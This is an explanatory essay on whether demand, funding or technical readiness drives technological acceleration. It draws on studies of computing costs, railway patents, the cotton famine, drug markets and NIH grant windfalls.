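# What makes a technology's progress speed up: funding, motivation or research readiness

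## What counts as acceleration, and three things that might cause it

Technological acceleration is a lasting rise in the rate at which a technology's measured performance or cost improves. Many technologies improved little for decades and then improved rapidly, and historians, economists and engineers disagree about why. People may have come to expect a larger reward, more money may have reached the work, or the knowledge, parts and tools that the technology needed may finally have existed. People debate the same three explanations for why artificial intelligence progressed slowly for decades and then quickly.

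Calculating machines show this pattern. In 1642 Blaise Pascal built the oldest one that survives, but Nordhaus (2007) estimates in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* that people made fewer than 100 working calculators before 1800. He also tracked the inflation-adjusted cost of a fixed amount of calculation, from clerks working by hand up to 2006. Before 1945 the cost fell by about 0.6% a year, too little to distinguish from no change. Over the next decade it fell by about 36% a year (45% on a logarithmic scale). He dates the break to 1944 using a statistical test, though neighbouring years fit nearly as well. Coyle and Hampton (2023) found in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* that costs were still falling rapidly, and that the decline had slowed only since the mid-2010s.

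All three possible causes changed at about the same time in the 1940s, so the date of the break fits each of them equally well. The war gave armies an urgent use for fast calculation, such as working out the paths of shells. Military money subsidised the work, and Kline and Rosenberg's *An Overview of Innovation* lists the computer with jet aircraft and synthetic rubber as technologies that had this support. Engineers had also learned to calculate with vacuum tubes, which are electronic switches with no moving parts.

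### Inventing, improving and spreading

People use "progress" for several events that may be decades apart: a first working version, a version good enough to use, faster improvement, and wide adoption. The Wright brothers' aeroplane flew in 1903, but Kline and Rosenberg call it economically worthless in that form. They also cite John Enos's study of four new oil-refining processes, which found that introducing the processes cut costs by an average of 1.5% a year and that later improvements to them cut costs by considerably more. Sometimes progress involves no famous invention. Better alloys, hotter boilers and many small changes cut the coal that power stations burned per kilowatt-hour from 7 pounds in 1910 to less than nine-tenths of a pound in the 1960s.

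Fast improvement is also different from accelerating improvement. Woo and Magee (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, write a technology's performance as

P(t) = P(t₀) × e^(k(t − t₀)),

where t₀ is a starting date and k is the yearly rate of improvement. A fast technology has a large k. An accelerating one has a k that rises. According to *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018), k ranges from 3.1% to 65% a year across technologies but stays roughly constant within each. This matters for reading graphs, because a technology that improves by a steady 40% a year gains more in its twentieth year than in its first ten together. On an ordinary graph that looks like a take-off, though nothing has changed and there is nothing to explain. A true break like that of 1944 is a different matter.

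A single jump in progress differs from acceleration. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 37 technological trends, partly to help people judge whether AI might advance abruptly, and found ten events that each clearly added more than a century's worth of progress at the old rate. One was the steamship *Great Eastern*, about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It lost money, and on many measures forty years passed before anyone built a larger one. Progress was more sustained in superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. After discovering a surprising ceramic superconductor in 1986, researchers found one related material after another, and the record temperature rose from around 30 kelvin to about 125 by 1988. Grace reads this as a new rate of progress, which is much closer to acceleration.

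The choice of measure can produce a jump by itself. Aeroplanes got faster for years after 1903, but this didn't affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919, when an aeroplane first had the range to cross without stopping. It flew about four times as fast as the best liner.

Adoption and improvement follow different timetables. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, traced 13 successful technologies from invention to widespread use and found a median of 32 years. Flat-screen televisions took 20 years and the car took 69. Solar cells took 37 years just to get from the laboratory to their first commercial use on the grid. Woo and Magee compared adoption with improvement for 18 products and found that those built on faster-improving technologies spread faster. But when adoption later slowed, improvement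 did not. This is evidence against the idea that competition among firms for a young market drives improvement, though the sample is small.

However, bursts of progress may need no outside cause. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, analysed over 6.8 million attempts at record performance in nine fields, from superconductors to Formula 1 racing, and found that every field had long standstills broken by clusters of records. In their model, each attempt either starts afresh or tries to improve one component of the best existing solution. When a component improves, the search moves to the next, where gains may come easily, so one record tends to bring others even if funding and motivation stay the same.

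However, Yin and Wang measure time in attempts rather than years, and money can buy attempts. In their model, the number of records after n attempts grows roughly as n / ln n, so going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 multiplies the records by about 7.5. A funder who paid for those attempts to be made in half the time would speed up progress per year without changing how the number of records grows with attempts.

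### Motivation, funding and readiness

Motivation is how much people expect to gain from a technology, in money or otherwise (winning a war, satisfying curiosity, fame). Funding is the money, staff and equipment that reach the work, whatever the expected gain. Readiness means that the knowledge, components, materials and tools a technology needs already exist. Each of these is a prerequisite, such as a light engine for an aeroplane.

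These often rise together, but they can come apart. A disease may matter enormously to millions of people who cannot pay for a cure, so that the need is great and the research budget tiny. A machine that everybody wants may lack a part. *Timing Technology*, an essay about products that arrived too early, gives virtual reality as an example: people foresaw it in the 1950s, more than half a century before computers and screens were good enough, and pioneers kept winning grants for it in the meantime. Later the shortage may have been one of attention. Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset maker Oculus, has said that someone could have built his device in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, but nobody was looking. (It is the sort of thing a founder would say, and it is hard to check.)

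Grace's cases include other mismatches. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic worked for about a month in 1858, and the next working one came eight years later. The delay was mostly due to lack of support, though the first cable's quick failure suggests the engineers also had more to learn. Germany's Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles up, while the previous record Grace could find was about one mile. The jump may have been so large because such a gun had been feasible for some time and nobody had thought it worth building.

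Economists usually argue about two causes instead of three. Demand-pull holds that markets and needs determine how much people invent and where, while technology-push holds that advances in knowledge determine what they invent and when. Gross and colleagues describe the practical lesson of technology-push as putting more resources into research. That treats money and knowledge as one cause, but we need to separate them to explain why a well-funded project stalls. Kline and Rosenberg call the whole argument artificial in one sense, since a market need leads to a new design and a successful design creates new market conditions. They are right about this cycle, but one can still ask what started it at a particular date.

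### Crawford's two gates

Jason Crawford (2022), who writes on the history of technology, has a simple model for deciding when a long wait is puzzling. In The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* he argues that an invention must pass two gates. The gate of technical possibility covers four kinds of prerequisite:

- scientific foundations (no antibiotics before the germ theory)
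- components (no aeroplane before the internal combustion engine)
- materials (no skyscraper before cheap steel girders)
- manufacturing techniques (precision machining for gears and chains)

A technology passes the gate of market demand only if someone can offer it at a price people will pay. Kline and Rosenberg had earlier described two similar gauntlets, one technological and one commercial. Crawford does not count prototypes. He considers early light bulbs and threshing machines unfinished inventions because the bulbs burned out too soon and the machines kept breaking down.

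The wait for an invention should be measured from when both conditions are met, and some delay after that is normal. Somebody has to get the idea, free themselves from other work, find money and get through a lot of failures. Crawford would expect this to take many years for a recent invention, several decades for one in the eighteenth or nineteenth century, and centuries for anything earlier. The gap of more than fifty years between Newcomen's steam engine and Watt's does not surprise him. Waits are shorter when there is more research, researchers communicate easily and the market is large, and longer when there is a taboo. Some apparent delays disappear when measured from the right date. Reading flags at a distance requires a telescope on board, for example, so navies were not as late to adopt flag signalling in the late 1700s as the simplicity of the idea suggests.

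A long delay needs further explanation only when nothing obvious was holding the technology back. The flying shuttle, a device for faster weaving, may be such a case. A list on The Roots of Progress cites the historian Anton Howes, who found no technological, economic, legal or social barrier to it before its invention in 1733. Such cases seem to be rare. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* reports Brian Potter's finding that people invent most useful technologies fairly soon after they become possible.

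A reader of Crawford's essay commented that the model is not really falsifiable, and the complaint has some merit. Crawford writes that he cannot immediately think of a gap the model fails to explain, which is unsurprising when a delay can be attributed to research effort, market size or taboos. The model also deals with when a practical version of a technology arrives, and explains little about how fast the technology improves afterwards. Applying it to acceleration means treating each major improvement as an invention with its own gates.

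### Why the speed-up alone does not reveal its cause

A made-up formula helps here. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that

yearly improvement in per cent = readiness × √funding.

The square root represents diminishing returns, so four times the funding only doubles the rate of improvement. If readiness and funding both start at 1, the technology improves by 1 × 1 = 1% a year. Tripling readiness alone raises that rate to 3%, and so does multiplying funding alone by nine. Someone with only the performance record could not tell which had happened. Making both changes raises the rate to 3 × 3 = 9%.

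Dividing the credit for that 9% is hard because the split depends on which change comes first. If readiness rises before funding, it adds 2 percentage points and funding then adds 6. If funding rises first, the figures are reversed. Since each change triples the rate, it seems fair to credit them equally.

But suppose the budget grew only because readiness rose, as when a laboratory result attracts investors. Then the whole gain is due to readiness, even though half of it came through the larger budget. The reverse can also happen, if the larger budget pays for the research that triples readiness. So we need to know why funding changed as well as by how much. The best evidence comes from a natural experiment, an event outside the inventors' control that changes one cause and leaves the others mostly unchanged.

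### The danger of circular reasoning

Readiness easily becomes a circular explanation. Someone sees that a technology succeeded, concludes that it must have been ready, and then explains the success by its readiness. No evidence could count against such an explanation. For example, the videophone flopped after the 1964 New York World's Fair, and people used to say that callers did not want to be seen. Then smartphones made video calls ordinary, and *Timing Technology* argues instead that the old machines were not good enough. That may well be true, but the later success of video calls does not prove it. The other two views have the same weakness, since one can always say afterwards that demand was too weak or the budget too small.

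Avoiding this problem requires evidence that does not depend on the outcome. In *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, another essay on his site The Roots of Progress, Crawford lists the evidence he would want before accepting that something could not have come earlier: a strong motive, several previous attempts (some of them working), a measurable shortfall in those attempts, and a new component that closed it. His main example is ENIAC, the electronic computer of 1945. Vacuum tubes let it multiply over 2,000 times faster than the Harvard Mark I, a working machine that used magnetic relays. Crawford concludes that the computer was impossible before the vacuum tube amplifier of 1907.

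This is good evidence about the earliest possible date, but ENIAC came 38 years after the tube. Crawford is unsure whether more reliable tubes were also necessary or whether only an insight was missing. The tube alone therefore cannot explain why Nordhaus's break came in the 1940s rather than the 1920s, and the war and the funding it brought remain serious candidates.

A forecast would be better still. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that new combinations of technologies leave traces in technical language before they appear. A measure based on those traces would avoid the circularity described above. But it might still reflect funding and excitement, since engineers write about what they are paid to work on.

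### What each view predicts

The views differ most clearly when one cause moves without the others.

If funding sets the pace, money that arrives while a prerequisite is missing should still speed up improvement once the new staff and equipment are in place. If readiness sets the pace, the money should mostly pay for failed attempts, unless it goes into developing the missing prerequisite, in which case the two explanations become hard to separate. If expected payoff sets the pace, the result should depend on how long the money lasts, because a sponsor who cannot see a return will eventually stop paying, and progress should slow as the budget shrinks.

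The readiness view implies that when a prerequisite arrives without new money, small and poorly funded groups should start making rapid progress, often several of them independently, and large budgets should come later. The funding view implies that the prerequisite should go unused until somebody pays to develop it. The payoff view implies that it should go unused until somebody sees what they would gain from it, even if money is plentiful.

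If expected payoff determines how fast a technology improves, a jump in demand should redirect inventors to the field where demand rose. Improvement should then speed up there but not in neighbouring fields that rely on the same science, which is the pattern economists look for in demand-pull studies. If funding is the constraint, the jump should matter only where it increases research budgets, so a new disease among the poor would change little. If the technology is not ready, buyers should pay higher prices and get more copies of the existing design, with no faster improvement.

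Synthetic rubber comes close to a natural experiment in how demand affects progress. Kline and Rosenberg report that scientists had largely finished the basic research before the First World War, but natural rubber stayed cheap between the wars and synthetic rubber had poor prospects. Then the Second World War cut off much of the natural supply. Development money followed, costs fell as production grew, and the market survived into peacetime. The timing clearly fits demand, followed closely by public funding, as the cause. But the chemistry had been known for decades, so we can't tell from this case what the same emergency would have achieved without it.

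## The view that expected payoff sets the pace

The rush to make synthetic rubber happened in an emergency, but the American economist Jacob Schmookler argued that ordinary markets steer invention in much the same way all the time. One chapter of his 1966 book *Invention and Economic Growth* is titled "The amount of invention is governed by the extent of the market".

Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, summarizes the argument in two premises. The first is that many people are able to invent and will work on whatever problem pays. The second is that a larger market attracts more invention, partly because an improvement earns more there and partly because more people work in the field, so someone inventive is more likely to find a problem worth solving.

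A made-up example shows why market size matters. Suppose an improved brake costs $1 million to develop and would earn its inventor 1% of what railways spend on equipment in a year. If they spend $50 million, the brake earns $500,000 and isn't worth developing. If they spend $200 million, it earns $2 million and somebody will probably develop it. The engineering knowledge is the same in both cases. (Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has applied similar reasoning to AI.)

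### Why knowledge alone does not explain the date

Schmookler (1962), in *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge*, accepted that every invention builds on earlier ideas. But he thought this didn't explain why an invention comes when it does, perhaps long after the knowledge for it exists, or why people make some of the possible inventions and not others. He expected to find the explanation mainly in anticipated costs and benefits. Knowledge still matters on this account because it makes inventing cheaper, a role Nelson (1959) had already described in *The Economics of Invention*.

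Schmookler's boldest example is the car. Engineers built steam-driven road vehicles before railway locomotives, and steam buses ran on some English roads for a few years in the early nineteenth century. As late as 1900, experts disagreed about whether steam, electricity or petrol would win. Schmookler concluded that the car industry could have started nearly a hundred years earlier if the rich of that time had wanted mechanical toys. But Crawford's gate of market demand requires a product cheap or reliable enough to sell in numbers, and Schmookler gives no evidence that anyone could have made such a steam carriage in 1800.

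He found better evidence in the railways. He compared about 90,000 American railway patents with railway investment and share prices over a century, and found that the three rose and fell together. Share prices reached their all-time high in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912, and all three then declined as road transport grew. Patents usually changed direction one to three years after investment, but the Patent Office took a year or two to grant them, so inventing and investing probably changed direction at about the same time.

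Schmookler tested whether the inventions caused the investment, using a list of about 250 important railway inventions. These led investment at six turning points, lagged it at six and tied at two, even though he chose the date that favoured this explanation wherever a turning point was doubtful. He also wrote that science in the industries he studied was "like a book on a reference shelf". His colleagues had looked for scientific discoveries behind roughly 1,000 important inventions in railways, farming, papermaking and oil refining, and found one or two that a discovery seemed to have prompted directly, though for most inventions the records mention no stimulus of any kind.

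He conceded that the inventions that establish an industry must come before the investment, so his claim covers only what happens afterwards. Oil refining shows how much this leaves out. Invention in refining boomed twice, first when people wanted kerosene for lamps and again when they wanted petrol for cars. Demand drove the second boom, but an earlier invention, the internal combustion engine, had created that demand.

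In a companion article, *Economic Sources of Inventive Activity*, Schmookler (1962) writes that technology chronically tends to lag behind demand. This is awkward for his view, because if demand usually comes first, it can't alone explain when the technology arrives. He does suggest that an old demand may grow stronger shortly before somebody satisfies it, which would help explain the timing, but one would have to show this case by case.

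Patents also may not be a reliable measure of progress. Schmookler reports that he and two other researchers each compared industries' patents with their output per unit of input, and that none found a consistent relationship. So even if patents rose and fell exactly with market size, it would still be unclear whether larger markets make technologies improve faster.

### Comparing industries

Schmookler's best-known test compares industries instead of years. For up to 23 industries between 1936 and 1950, he counted the patents on capital goods (machines and equipment) that each industry would use and compared the counts with how much each industry invested. Investment accounted for 85 to 92% of the variation in patents, and an industry that invested twice as much had about twice as many patents.

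When he sorted patents by the industry that produced them, that industry's sales accounted for only about 43% of the variation. He thought the difference was due to technological opportunity. On this reading, a chemical or electronics firm makes more inventions per dollar of sales than a sugar refiner because it can draw on a rich and growing body of knowledge, but demand still determines which customers it invents for.

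Scherer doubted the sample because it included too many old industries, such as clothing and timber, and only 6 to 8% of American patents. The two results also came from different sets of patents. For his retest, he gathered 15,112 patents that 443 large American corporations received in 1976 and 1977. Four students with mostly technical backgrounds read every patent and recorded which of 245 manufacturing industries it came from and which would use it. The results below are r², the share of the variation between industries that each measure accounts for.

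| Patents sorted by | Compared with | Schmookler | Scherer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry using the capital goods | Investment | 0.85–0.92 | 0.54 |
| Industry using the materials | Purchases or value added | not tested | 0.15–0.20 |
| Industry of origin | Sales | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Industry of origin | Sales and type of technology | not tested | 0.81 |

Scherer's retest still found a link between demand and invention for machines, but a weaker one than Schmookler had found. Demand explained little of the variation in new materials. Scherer also found diminishing returns. When he compared percentage changes, 10% more investment went with about 7% more capital-goods patents. On that basis, r² was nearly the same for using industries (0.38) as for industries of origin (0.35), so the contrast on which Schmookler had based his argument almost disappeared.

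As the last row of the table shows, r² rose from 0.24 to 0.81 when Scherer put industries into seven groups according to how rich he judged their knowledge to be. Electronics and organic chemicals produced several times as many patents for each extra dollar of sales as mechanical industries did. He assigned the groups before running any analysis, which guards against the circular reasoning of calling a field ready because it progressed quickly. But he was writing around 1980 and already knew that electronics was an active field, which may have influenced his grouping.

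The direction of cause remains uncertain in both studies. A successful invention can raise sales and so encourage customers to invest. Dawid, Pellegrino and Vivarelli (2017), in *The Role of Demand in Fostering Product vs Process Innovation*, point out that patents come some time after the invention, so a patent that follows a rise in sales may record an invention that helped cause the rise. They also list a reason for the correlation that has little to do with incentives, which is that sales pay for research. Schmookler himself noted that many firms set research budgets at a fixed percentage of sales. In such a firm, invention would follow the market even if nobody thought about future profit.

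### How a shortage can redirect invention

Economists have since developed a more exact theory, called directed technical change, of how markets influence which technologies people improve. John Hicks suggested in 1932 that when an input to production becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Daron Acemoglu's 2002 model adds an opposing effect, in which designing machines that work with an input pays better as the input becomes more abundant, because more people need them.

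Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, explains the model with two kinds of raw cotton, American and Indian. The value of a new machine design for Indian cotton is

V = β × p^(1/α) × Z / r,

where Z is the amount of Indian cotton in use, p is the price of cloth made from it, r is the interest rate, and α and β are constants. A larger Z raises V directly, which is the market-size effect. But more Indian cotton also means more cloth, which lowers p and so lowers V. This is the price effect.

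Which effect is larger depends on how far the price falls. Suppose that α is one half, so that the value of a design, V, depends on the square of the cloth price, p, and that the supply of Indian cotton doubles. If the price falls by 20%, V changes by a factor of 2 × 0.8² = 1.28, so inventors have more reason to work on machines for Indian cotton. If the price falls by 40%, the factor is 2 × 0.6² = 0.72, so they have less reason to do so.

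The price falls less when the two kinds of cotton are easy to substitute for each other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. In Acemoglu's model, an elasticity above 1 means invention shifts towards the input that has become more abundant. If the elasticity is above 2, the new machines eventually raise demand for that input so much that its relative price ends up higher than before. One earlier estimate for Indian and American cotton was 1.96. Hanlon's own estimate was above 5.5, but it is imprecise and based on few years of data.

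### The cotton famine

The American Civil War tested this theory. In 1860 Britain's cotton textile industry, its largest manufacturing industry, got 77% of its raw cotton from the United States and 17% from India. After the war began in April 1861, the Union Navy blockaded the Southern ports. The industry's output fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or worked short hours. These events make a good natural experiment because British inventors had no influence over them and the British government hardly intervened in the market.

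The mills turned to Indian cotton, which was hard to use. Its seeds were small and clung to the fibres, and the American saw gin, the usual machine for removing them, cut the fibres up. Middlemen added dirt and salt water to increase the weight. Shippers pressed the cotton so tightly for the long voyage that it was hard to open. Hanlon could therefore tell from these problems which machines needed to change: gins, the openers and scutchers that loosened and cleaned the cotton, and the parts of carding machines that removed dirt.

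Hanlon compared patents on these three types of machine with patents on 19 other types used for preparing and spinning. The three made up about 4 to 6% of the total before the war, more than 15% at the peak in 1863, and 6% again by 1867. Allowing for the general trend, wartime patenting on them was about three times what it would otherwise have been. To see how easily chance could produce such a rise, he repeated the calculation for all 1,540 possible sets of three from the 22 types, and the real result was far outside the usual range.

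Inventors made the easier changes first. Patents for removing dirt during carding rose earliest, and many of these inventions needed only new parts on existing machines. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker, received orders to alter at least 1,085 carding machines during the war. Gins took longer because British firms had little experience with them. Dobson & Barlow made none before the war and then went through four designs in four years.

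A rush of patents might include many trivial ones, so Hanlon counted only those whose owners paid to renew them after three years. Fewer than a fifth did. These renewed patents rose by an even larger factor, although the result is not statistically significant on his most cautious test.

He also has some evidence that the machines worked better. Mills lost some of their raw cotton as dirt and damaged fibre, and the share lost rose sharply in 1862. If Indian cotton caused the whole increase, about 22% of it was wasted, compared with under 10% of other cotton. By 1866–68 the figure for Indian cotton had fallen by 19 to 30%, to between 15.5 and 17.9%. Some of this fall may have come from cleaner bales, since observers at the time reported that Indian growers and merchants were handling the crop better.

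Prices provide another check. Indian cotton at first became cheaper relative to American cotton, as expected when it was suddenly the more plentiful of the two. From late 1862 its relative price recovered, and it stayed at or above the pre-war level until 1874. Evidence from Brazil and Egypt helps rule out the possibility that the war simply pushed up the price of every substitute for American cotton. Each country had supplied only about 3% of British imports, too little to interest many inventors. Their cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but its relative price stayed low for as long as its relative supply stayed high. The comparison is imperfect because these were high-quality cottons that served a different part of the market.

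Spare cash is an unlikely explanation for the burst of invention, since the mills that needed the machines were in a deep slump. The expected market, however, had changed. By 1862 some observers thought the South might never again produce cotton as cheaply as it had with slave labour, which would make machines for Indian cotton useful well after the war. This favours motivation over funding, though Hanlon's evidence doesn't include what machine makers spent on research.

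However, this happened in a mature industry. Gins, scutchers and carding machines already existed, and Britain had a large machinery trade with the skill to improve them. Textiles accounted for more than 11% of British patents between 1855 and 1883. The shortage changed what people in the trade worked on, and perhaps how hard they worked, since patents in preparing and spinning rose overall while those in weaving did not. But within two years of the war's end, the three machine types' share of patents was back to normal. Temporarily redirecting work in this way is a much smaller effect than speeding up a stalled technology.

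### Larger markets for drugs

Medicine offers a slower natural experiment. Good drugs create large markets, so one can't simply compare drug sales with new drugs. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, instead used the ageing of the American baby boomers, because laboratory results could not have affected how many people turned 50 in a given year. They worked out which age groups used each category of drug, then calculated how its potential market changed as those groups' sizes and incomes changed.

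A 1% larger potential market was associated with about 4% more new non-generic drugs, and with 4 to 6% more drugs whose active ingredient was new to the American market. These percentages are so large because the potential market leaves out changes in drug use and spending within each age group. Acemoglu and Linn estimate that when the potential market grew by 1%, the actual market grew by about 4%, so the number of new drugs rose roughly in proportion to actual sales.

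The timing of drug approvals is some of the best evidence that expected payoff matters separately from funding. A drug typically reaches approval 10 to 15 years after the research, yet approvals matched the size of the market at the time of approval, or for some drugs five years later. Companies seem to have started work 10 to 20 years before the customers arrived, so it is difficult to see how revenue from those customers could have paid for the research.

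Their theoretical model also shows what demand can't do. A company with the best drug in its category earns a profit π each year until a better drug replaces it. If better drugs arrive at a rate of n per year and the interest rate is r, the leading position is worth π / (r + n). Let d be the rate of innovation that a unit of research spending produces. Companies spend more on research until it only just pays, which is when d × π / (r + n) = 1. Rearranging gives

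n = dπ − r,

or zero if the result is negative.

Suppose that the profit π is $100 million, the interest rate r is 5% and d is 0.002 per million dollars. Then n = 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, or one new drug about every seven years. If the market and the profit double, n rises to 0.35, or about one every three years. If the science is poor and d is only 0.0002, dπ is 0.02, which is less than the interest rate, so nobody does any research. Doubling the market raises dπ to 0.04, which is still too low. A technology in this position would stay stalled through a large rise in demand, until d improved or the market grew much larger still.

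Later estimates of the effect are mostly smaller. In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014) used sales from 14 countries and isolated the changes due to national income and deaths from each class of disease. They found that a 1% larger market brings about 0.23% more new drugs. At that rate, doubling a market would bring only about 17% more new drugs. Each additional new drug would require $2.5 billion of extra revenue. They suggest that companies may have used up the easier ideas, and that approval has become more expensive.

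The number of drug trials seems to respond more strongly to market size than the number of finished drugs does. Dubois and colleagues cite Margaret Blume-Kohout and Neeraj Sood's study of Medicare Part D, which gave older Americans subsidised prescriptions. In that study, a 1% larger market went with 2.8% more early-stage trials. The studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but Dubois and colleagues think it quite possible that a larger market brings many more trials while a smaller share of them succeed. If so, a higher expected payoff increases the number of attempts more reliably than it speeds up progress.

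The size of the effect has become a political question since 2022, when the Inflation Reduction Act allowed Medicare to negotiate the prices of some drugs. INET, an economics research institute, notes that models of how such cuts affect innovation give widely different predictions. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports a Bentley University study that predicts little harm, because the negotiated drugs bring in only about 10% of their makers' revenue and most had already earned substantial returns. This is a good answer to the worry that companies will run out of research money, but a weaker one to the worry that they will have less incentive to start projects that were barely worthwhile at the old prices.

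### Recent shocks to demand

Like the cotton famine, the Covid-19 pandemic shifted demand suddenly. In *Demand-Driven Technical Change*, Davis, Bloom and Codreanu (2026) searched American patent applications for technologies that support working from home. These technologies' share of applications rose by about two thirds within three years, and after five years it was still about 50% above its earlier level. The lasting increase was mostly in telecommunications, including video conferencing and speech recognition, and came overwhelmingly from American companies.

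This lasted longer than the burst in cotton machinery, presumably because many people kept working from home. But video calls already worked in 2020, so inventors were again improving existing technology. And a larger share of patents could mean that other fields lost inventors.

Exports allow a similar test because a manufacturer doesn't control how fast its foreign customers' economies grow. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, in *The Heterogeneous Impact of Market Size on Innovation*, found that French firms patented more when their export markets grew, but the whole increase came from firms that were already more productive. *Global Demand, Local Ideas* (2025), a Finnish study, also found that export demand raised patenting and that productive and financially strong firms benefited most.

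These results count against Schmookler's premise that inventive ability is widespread and flexible. When the market grew, only some firms could respond. The Finnish result suggests that others may have lacked money, in which case a larger expected payoff speeds up invention only where funding is available. Separating the effects of payoff and funding requires cases where firms receive money without a larger market, such as research grants.

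Patents are a doubtful measure of technological progress. In *Patents to Products*, Argente, Baslandze and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of product innovations came from firms that did not patent. They also found that larger firms' patents were less closely linked to new products, and argue that these firms have more reason to use patents to keep competitors out. When demand rises, a large firm has more to protect, so its patents might increase faster than its inventions.

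### Needs are not the same as demand

*The influence of market demand upon innovation* (Mowery and Rosenberg, 1979) is the best-known attack on the payoff view. The two economists reviewed the studies that people cited as proof that markets drive innovation. They judged many of the studies' conclusions invalid, mainly because some authors had used "demand" to mean almost any influence on an innovation.

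In a 1969 study, Meyers and Marquis asked companies what had led to their successful innovations. The main factor was a technical opportunity in 21% of cases, a market factor in 45% and a manufacturing factor in 30%. They added the last two together and classed three quarters of the innovations as responses to demand. But a manufacturing factor can be an engineer's wish to fix a troublesome production process, which can arise without any change in the market.

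*A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993) describes Mowery and Rosenberg's view that human wants are endless, and that demand should instead mean a shift in the demand curve, so that buyers want more of a product at the same price. If a new process makes steel cheaper and people buy more of it, the demand curve has not moved. Someone who sees only the growing sales could mistake the effect of the invention for its cause.

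People wanted a cure for infections for thousands of years, so that desire can't explain why one arrived in a particular decade. Anyone who explains the timing by expected payoff has to identify something that changed shortly before, such as a war, a richer population or a new group of patients.

The natural experiments largely overcome this part of the objection. The blockade of 1861, the ageing of the baby boomers and the pandemic all changed demand at known dates for reasons unrelated to the inventions, and invention then moved in the expected direction. Mowery and Rosenberg never denied that demand was necessary, and these studies show that it can also be a cause.

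The rest of Mowery and Rosenberg's objection, that supply matters as well, still stands, because none of these experiments involves a field where the basic knowledge was missing. Hanlon compared types of machine that engineers already knew how to build. Acemoglu and Linn adjusted for differences in scientific opportunity to isolate the effect of the market. That was sensible, but it means we can't use their main estimate to judge whether the market or scientific opportunity matters more.

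The period a researcher studies may also affect the answer. Chidamber and Kon describe a history of high-fructose corn syrup that draws on records from 1932 to 1972. The sweetener was a great commercial success in the United States because it replaced more expensive sugar, so a study of only its last few years of development might well have credited demand. The longer record led back to medical research on how cells use energy, done by people who were not trying to make a sweetener.

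## The view that funding sets the pace

The medical research behind high-fructose corn syrup eventually helped create a large business, but sweetener companies in the 1930s had little reason to fund it. Nobody could foresee how it would be used, any profit was decades away, and competitors could read the published results for free.

The economists Richard Nelson (in 1959) and Kenneth Arrow (in 1962) turned problems like these into a general argument that private firms spend too little on research. The argument is strongest for basic research, which aims at understanding instead of a product. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American wartime research, had made a version of it in 1945. According to Sampat's *Taking Stock*, Bush thought industry would pay for applied research but too little basic research, and wanted the government to fund basic research at universities.

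Suppose a project costs $10 million and has an even chance of working. If it works, it will be worth $200 million to society in 15 years, and the company funding it will receive a fifth of that, or $40 million. At an interest rate of 7%, money due in 15 years is worth about 36% as much today. The company's expected return is therefore 0.5 × $40 million × 0.36, or about $7 million, which is less than the project costs, so the company turns it down. The expected return to society is about $36 million, more than three times the cost. The company would go ahead if success were certain, if the return were immediate, or if it could keep 40% of the benefit.

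Delay and risk lower the project's value to society too, so they don't by themselves justify a subsidy. But they also make it hard to borrow. In *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs*, Howell (2019) notes that investors find it extremely difficult to assess a new energy technology, and that young companies often have no collateral. A good project can therefore go unfunded even if its owners would keep all the gains.

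On this view, promising work may wait years for a funder, and progress speeds up when one arrives. The payoff may already be enormous, but too little of it goes to whoever would have to fund the work. Not every shortage of money fits this description. NYU Stern's *SBIR Grants Boost Successful Outcomes for Clean-Energy Startups* attributes clean-energy companies' difficulties partly to long, risky and expensive development, but also to the lack of a price on carbon emissions. A carbon price would increase the payoff from clean energy, which a research grant would not do.

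Critics of subsidies reply that public money may replace private money that would have come anyway (crowding out), or that officials may choose the wrong projects. Funders favour fields that already look promising, so the best evidence again comes from natural experiments in which funding depended partly on luck.

### Windfalls in medical research

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest public funder of research. Its budget grew from $3.4 million in 1946 to $959 million in 1965. Even Bush came to have doubts about spending on this scale, and Sampat quotes him telling Congress in 1963 that a country that pours enough money into research will "inevitably support the trivial and mediocre".

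*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect of extra NIH money by exploiting a quirk in how the agency awards grants. Committees of scientists, each covering one branch of science, score the applications. Separate institutes, mostly organised by disease or part of the body, then fund their assigned applications in order of rank until the money runs out. An application just above the cutoff is probably no better than one just below it.

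The economists defined a research area as one branch of science applied to one disease, and looked at the 25 applications on either side of each institute's cutoff. If luck alone decided, about half of an area's applications in this group would win. Suppose ten of these applications come from research on cell signalling in cancer, and seven win instead of the expected five. At the average grant of $1.6 million, the two extra grants give that area a windfall of $3.2 million.

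These windfalls look random. An area's windfall in one year did not predict its funding in the year before or after. Among applications near the cutoff, those with better ranks did not lead to significantly more papers or patents.

Azoulay and colleagues then traced the money from grants to the scientific papers they supported, and from those papers to the company patents that cited them. An extra $10 million led to about 2.3 more such patents. Including company patents on related subjects that didn't cite NIH-funded work raised the figure to 2.7, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 5.4. If public money had simply pushed companies out of the field, this wider total would not have risen with funding. Overall, 1% more funding brought roughly 0.4% more patents.

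About half of the patents that resulted from NIH funding were for a different disease from the one the grant was meant for. This fits Nelson and Arrow's argument well, since a company working on one disease has little reason to pay for discoveries that help with others.

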